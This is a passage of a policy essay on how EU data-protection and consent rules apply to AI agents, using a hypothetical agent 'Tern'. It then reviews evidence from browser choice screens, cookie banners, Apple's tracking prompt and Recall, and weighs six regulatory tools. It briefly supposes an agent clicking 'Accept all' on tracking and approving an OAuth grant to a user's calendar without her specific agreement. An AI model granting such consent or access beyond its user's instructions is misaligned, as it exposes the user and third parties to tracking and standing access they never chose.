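The European Data Protection Board considered a similar problem in 2020 for budgeting apps, which see the names of people who have sent the user money. It called these people's details "silent party data". A company could use this data to provide the service the user asked for, but generally not for other purposes. By the same reasoning, Tern could read a cousin's email to draft a reply, but its maker shouldn't use that email to build a profile of the cousin. The rule limits how the data is used after Tern reads it, but doesn't give the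 cousin a way to refuse access or a practical way to find out about it.

### Employees and their employers' data

At work, Ruth also grants access to data that isn't hers to share. Her employer is responsible under the GDPR for the supplier contracts, customers' addresses and colleagues' sick notes in her mailbox. If Tern's maker handles this data for the employer, Article 28 requires a contract between the two companies. When Ruth clicks to accept the maker's standard terms, this will rarely create a contract that her employer has agreed to.

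The employer can therefore break the law without knowing that Tern exists. The employer must take steps to ensure that staff handle personal data only on its instructions, and if an intruder gets in through Tern, it must normally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach. The employee who connected Context.ai exposed Vercel to this kind of risk.

The law places most of this burden on the employer, although the agent's maker is better able to notice the problem at the time. Tern can detect from Ruth's email address that she is connecting a work account. Its maker could hold the connection until an administrator approves it, but the GDPR does not explicitly require this.

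### When the agent clicks Accept

An agent that browses the web will come across other companies' consent screens. If Tern visits a supplier's site for Ruth and presses "Accept all", the site records Ruth's consent even though she never saw the notice.

The GDPR doesn't explicitly require people to click for themselves, so Ruth could arguably consent through Tern if she had told it what to accept. But a general instruction to order samples is hardly specific and informed agreement to tracking by dozens of advertising companies. The reasoning in *Planet49* supports this, because a site that can't tell whether a person read a box they left ticked can tell even less from a click by software. The site must still be able to prove consent, and it may have no way of knowing that Ruth didn't click herself.

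The problem gets worse when the screen asks for account access as well as tracking. Tern might sign Ruth up for a freight-booking service and approve an OAuth grant to her calendar in the process. A company she has never heard of would then have standing access to her calendar because an agent approved it to finish a task. Makers could prevent this by having the agent refuse optional tracking, since refusing needs nobody's consent, and hand every request for account access back to the user.

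## Have rules on defaults and consent screens worked elsewhere?

The laws that might govern Tern's setup are largely untested on agents, but regulators and platform owners have already changed the defaults and consent screens of browsers, websites and phone apps. Researchers have measured some of the results. The table shows what changed in three such cases, and in a fourth where Microsoft gave way to public criticism.

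| Case | Default | Wording | Order of options | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU browser choice screens, 2024 | Replaced by a choice, which iPhone users could at first skip | Apple and Google write it | Mostly random | One, or two for some iPhone users |
| EU cookie rules, 2018 onwards | Tracking off until the visitor agrees | Websites write it | Refusing should be as easy as accepting | Roughly one per website |
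| Apple's tracking prompt, 2021 | Tracking off until the user agrees | Apple writes it, except for the app's reason | Apple fixes it | One per app |
| Microsoft's Recall, 2024 | Changed from on to off | Clear "Yes" and "No" | No change reported | One question at setup |

### Browser choice screens

Since 7 March 2024 the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest technology platforms, has required Apple and Google to let phone users choose a browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared Firefox use in 27 EU countries with use in 43 other countries. From the 15th month on, Firefox use in the EU was 113% higher on iPhones than it would have been without the rule, but only 12% higher on Android.

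The two companies applied the same rule differently. Apple showed the screen to everyone who opened its Safari browser on an updated phone. Google showed it mainly on new or reset devices, and usually left its own browser, Chrome, pinned to the home screen even when the user picked another. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that the Android screen raised Firefox use by 33% to 68% among people who saw it. Limited exposure to the screen on Android therefore explains much of the gap between the platforms, but probably not all of it.

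Apple's first version of the screen had a "Not Now" button. A software update in December 2024 removed the button, made people scroll through the whole list, and asked them a second time when Safari was still their default. In the monthly estimates, converted to percentages, Firefox's gain was 55% to 60% from the fourth month to the tenth, and 98% by the thirteenth. The timing suggests that the new screen mattered, though it can't show whether removing the button or asking again had more effect.

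These percentages start from a low base. The technology writer John Gruber, quoted in *Firefox Benefits From Browser Choice Screens* (2025), objects that rival browsers have at best doubled a tiny share that is still tiny. The data also cover only Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

Firefox's retention on iPhones is five times higher when people pick it on the choice screen, according to a Mozilla figure reported by OSnews. This is some evidence that the people who switched got what they wanted. Most other users probably spent a few seconds confirming the browser they already had.

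The evidence for search engines is weaker. *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (2026) argues that people have misread a study of the EU's Android search screen as proof that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant company's share. It also says competition experts simply assumed for over ten years that the browser screen the EU imposed on Microsoft in 2010 had worked. In the American search experiment, hardly any Google users switched when they had to choose. A choice screen can help the minority who are dissatisfied with the default, but it won't move people who prefer it.

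*Designing Better Remedies* (2025) points out that screens imposed by regulators often reach the public without the careful testing companies give their own interfaces. It recommends user research before a regulator settles on a design.

### Cookie banners

Compliance with the cookie rules has been slow. For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries. Among the 2,479 sites where they detected a banner throughout, the share offering options to both accept and refuse rose from 2.9% in September 2018 to 30.7% in September 2024. Their method missed about half of all banners, so the trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

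Fines seem to have helped. In France, refusal buttons spread quickly after the CNIL fined Google and Facebook at the end of 2021 for making it harder to refuse than to accept. Dimova and colleagues found no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendation in 2020, or after the grace period ended in March 2021.

Across countries, however, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (r = 0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42). Countries that publish guidance may also differ in other ways that affect compliance. One of the researchers works for the CNIL, France's data protection regulator.

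Many websites buy their banners from specialist companies. These companies could in principle have fixed thousands of sites at once, but Dimova and colleagues found little sign that they did. In 2024, 55% of sites using Cookiebot's banner had a refusal button, compared with 13% of those using Cookies Consent. Direct pressure on websites worked better. The campaign group noyb challenged 500 sites in May 2021, and 42% had fixed their banners by August.

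More people refused cookies where refusing became easy. *I Refuse if You Let Me* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2023) studied a banner company that added a one-click "Reject All" button for European visitors in August 2022. The share of these visitors who refused at least some cookies rose from 3.5% to 20.6%. The refusal rate stayed flat in other regions, where people still saw the old banner, so the button probably caused the increase. These figures exclude people who ignored the banner.

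Tracking fell too, at least in France. CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023) reports that the share of popular sites setting more than six third-party cookies before the visitor had made any choice fell from 24% to 12% in 19 months. But *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) cites research showing that many sites keep collecting data from visitors who have refused.

Consent banners take up people's time, and many people misunderstand them. For *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) replaced the banners that American volunteers saw during a week of normal browsing. People spent an average of 7.3 seconds on a neutral banner. If all 53 sites they visited in a week had shown one, they would have spent six and a half minutes on them, worth about $4 at the average wage. About 52% believed that closing a banner meant refusing, but most American sites treat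 it as acceptance.

Farronato and colleagues estimate that the best possible banners would be worth $0.60 more per user per week than current American ones, plus another $0.20 if people understood what closing them did. Replacing the banners with a single choice in the browser would add $3.70 to that. In a May 2026 summary, they give browser-level controls a smaller but still large advantage, with a benefit 150% greater than that of banning manipulative designs. The result depends heavily on the value placed on a few seconds of someone's time.

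So the cookie rules brought some people closer to what they wanted, but made nearly everyone click more.

### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple enforces this itself by withholding the phone's advertising identifier from any app without permission. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) found that the trackable share of American ad traffic on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%. Advertisers paid 51% more for trackable traffic than for untrackable traffic, so the drop reduced publishers' ad revenue from Apple users by about 21%.

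The 18% includes users whom the app never asked, so it isn't the share of people who say yes when asked. The analytics company Adjust found that 35% of people who saw the prompt in spring 2025 agreed. A competitor, AppsFlyer, put consent at 50% around the same time, according to Advanced Television's *Data* (2025).

Companies have also learned how to get more people to accept. Many first show a screen of their own explaining why they want permission. AdExchanger describes a game that gained 5% more acceptances just by rearranging the buttons on that screen.

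It is unclear how well the prompt that Apple requires of other companies reflects what people want. In *ATT vs. Personalized Ads*, Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) randomly showed 11,000 iPhone users either that prompt or the friendlier one Apple uses for its own personalised ads. Of those shown the required prompt, 13% said they would agree, compared with 25% of those shown the friendlier one. The required prompt also increased the share who wrongly thought the app would get their location, by nine percentage points.

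The answers were hypothetical, and two of the five researchers work for Meta, which expected Apple's changes to cost it about $10 billion in a year. But competition authorities had similar concerns. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that France fined Apple €150 million and Italy fined it €98.6 million in 2025 over its tracking rules.

Apple's tracking prompt did much less damage to app developers than critics predicted. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, found that releases of new apps dropped sharply but recovered within weeks. However, they had no data on profits, so some developers may have stayed in business while earning less.

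Developers seem to have adapted by collecting other data. PPC Land describes a July 2026 study by the economist Reinhold Kesler, who followed more than 580,000 apps. Hardly any began charging because of the prompt. But among apps that survived until 2025, the share that disclosed collecting data rose from 16.9% to 40.9%. Some of this increase probably reflects better disclosure, since many apps hadn't yet filled in Apple's privacy labels in 2021. Still, newer apps more often collect names and email addresses, which can identify people without Apple's identifier.

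### Microsoft's reversal on Recall

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so people can search for what they have seen. Microsoft meant to ship it on by default, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft announces Windows 11 24H2 is still coming despite Recall controversy*. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows' Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024) describes criticism from security researchers and scrutiny from British regulators.

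Microsoft gave way after 18 days, saying in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on. It also strengthened the encryption, and a week later it postponed the general release. An employer can stop Recall from saving pictures on work computers but can't turn on saving for an employee.

Public pressure worked much faster here than the cookie rules did, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Microsoft had announced Recall before releasing it, and people could easily imagine a computer taking pictures of their bank statements. An overly broad OAuth scope is harder to turn into a news story. Because the change came before launch, there is no earlier group of users to compare, so we can't tell from this case how many people would have kept Recall on without wanting it.

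### Six tools for agents

Each of these cases suggests ways to regulate agents. Some of the tools below have supporters in other fields, while the argument for the rest is inferred from the evidence.

| Tool | Closest test | Proponents or basis | Burden on a small maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk access off by default | Apple's prompt | Inference from the evidence on defaults | Some users give up before seeing what the agent can do |
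| Compulsory active choice | Browser choice screens | EU law for browsers; Carroll and colleagues for some pension decisions | An extra screen |
| Expiry of grants | No direct test | Inference from stolen tokens; Carroll and colleagues suggest yearly pension choices | Interrupted tasks and requests for help |
| Published acceptance and withdrawal rates | No direct test | Inference from the conflicting figures on Apple's prompt | Regular reporting |
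| Inspection of interface tests | No direct test | *Designing Better Remedies* wants tests of mandated screens; inspecting companies' own tests is an inference | Little, if it runs no tests |
| Platform rules | Apple's prompt | Dimova and colleagues and Farronato and colleagues support browser-level consent | Dependence on a larger competitor |

**An off default** has the strongest numerical evidence, since Apple's rule cut trackable traffic by 55 percentage points. For agents, it would matter most for settings that take effect without a click, such as permission to spend money or permanently delete files without asking, and much less for OAuth grants.

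The main objection is that turning access off by default can be wrong for most people. With a neutral banner, 61% of the volunteers in the cookie experiment accepted everything, and acceptance was the best default for people who closed the banner in Farronato and colleagues' model. This is a good reason to limit the rule to access that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Makers would also try to persuade users to switch access on, as app developers did with their explanatory screens, so the rule would need to limit repeated requests.

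**Compulsory active choice** can work, but the browser screens show that the details matter a lot. A rule that covered only new installations, as Google's screen mostly did, would miss Omar and every other existing user. If people could skip the question, many would keep the maker's default.

Prompt fatigue is a smaller problem here than with cookies, because Ruth would answer the five questions only once. At 7.3 seconds each, they would take her about 37 seconds. But if she had to answer them for every agent and after every update, they would soon become as tiresome as cookie banners.

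**Expiry** has the least evidence behind it. Apple's second browser screen suggests that some people change their minds when asked again, but Apple repeated the question only to people who had stayed with Safari. An agent's maker that asked again only after a refusal would be nagging. An expiry rule avoids this by requiring the maker to ask again when people have said yes.

The main drawbacks of expiry are extra prompts and interrupted tasks, and it doesn't stop a thief who uses a token the day after stealing it. A regulator could reasonably start with grants that people have stopped using, where expiry would cause the least disruption.

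Requiring makers to publish acceptance and withdrawal rates would help outsiders learn how many people keep an agent's default access, which they can't find out now. The rule would have to define the rates precisely. Suppose 1,000 people install an agent, 600 reach the screen about payments and 300 accept. The maker could accurately report that 30% of installers accepted or that 50% of people who saw the screen did. Apple's prompt caused the same kind of confusion.

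Even a well-defined rate is ambiguous, because 90% acceptance could result from a useful feature or a misleading screen. A maker might also keep its withdrawal rate low by making consent harder to withdraw. Regulators could use the rates to decide which products to examine, but shouldn't treat them as proof. Exempting makers with few users would spare small companies the work and lose little information.

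**Inspecting interface tests** would give regulators better evidence. Companies often know how a screen affects people because they test different versions on real users. *Privacy Barometer 2025 Edition* (2025), by Commanders Act, which sells consent tools, advertises up to 25% more consent from such tests. An inspector could check whether an agent's maker had tested a clearer screen and dropped it because fewer people accepted.

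Makers might stop testing, or stop keeping records. According to Baviskar and colleagues, Apple says it ran no such tests on its tracking prompts, so an inspector would have found nothing. Requiring the largest makers to test whether users understand their screens would deal with this. Regulators would also need enough staff to read the results, and Dimova and colleagues note that many privacy regulators already lack the resources to keep up with the advertising industry.

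**Platform rules** are the easiest to enforce. A website can ignore a user's refusal of cookies, but a mail provider can refuse to issue a broad token or cancel an old one, whatever the agent's maker wants. Providers could also offer one setting for all agents, so people wouldn't have to answer the same questions repeatedly. Such a setting would suit firm prohibitions, such as "no agent may permanently delete my mail", better than permissions, because Ruth might trust one agent with her calendar and not another.

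The drawback is that companies that are already powerful would gain more power. Google and Microsoft run many of the world's mailboxes and also sell AI assistants. If either wrote a discouraging screen for rival agents and an encouraging one for its own, it could gain the kind of advantage Baviskar and colleagues measured for Apple. Regulators could require the same screen for rival agents and the company's own, but they would have to act faster than those in France and Italy, which fined Apple about four years after it introduced its prompt.

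A platform rule can also push makers towards worse ways of getting access. If mail providers made OAuth grants much harder to get, Tern's maker could ask for Ruth's password or have Tern work through her signed-in browser instead. Either would give Tern more access than a narrow OAuth scope. The rule would therefore have to cover those routes too, but a mail provider can't always tell an agent's clicks from Ruth's.
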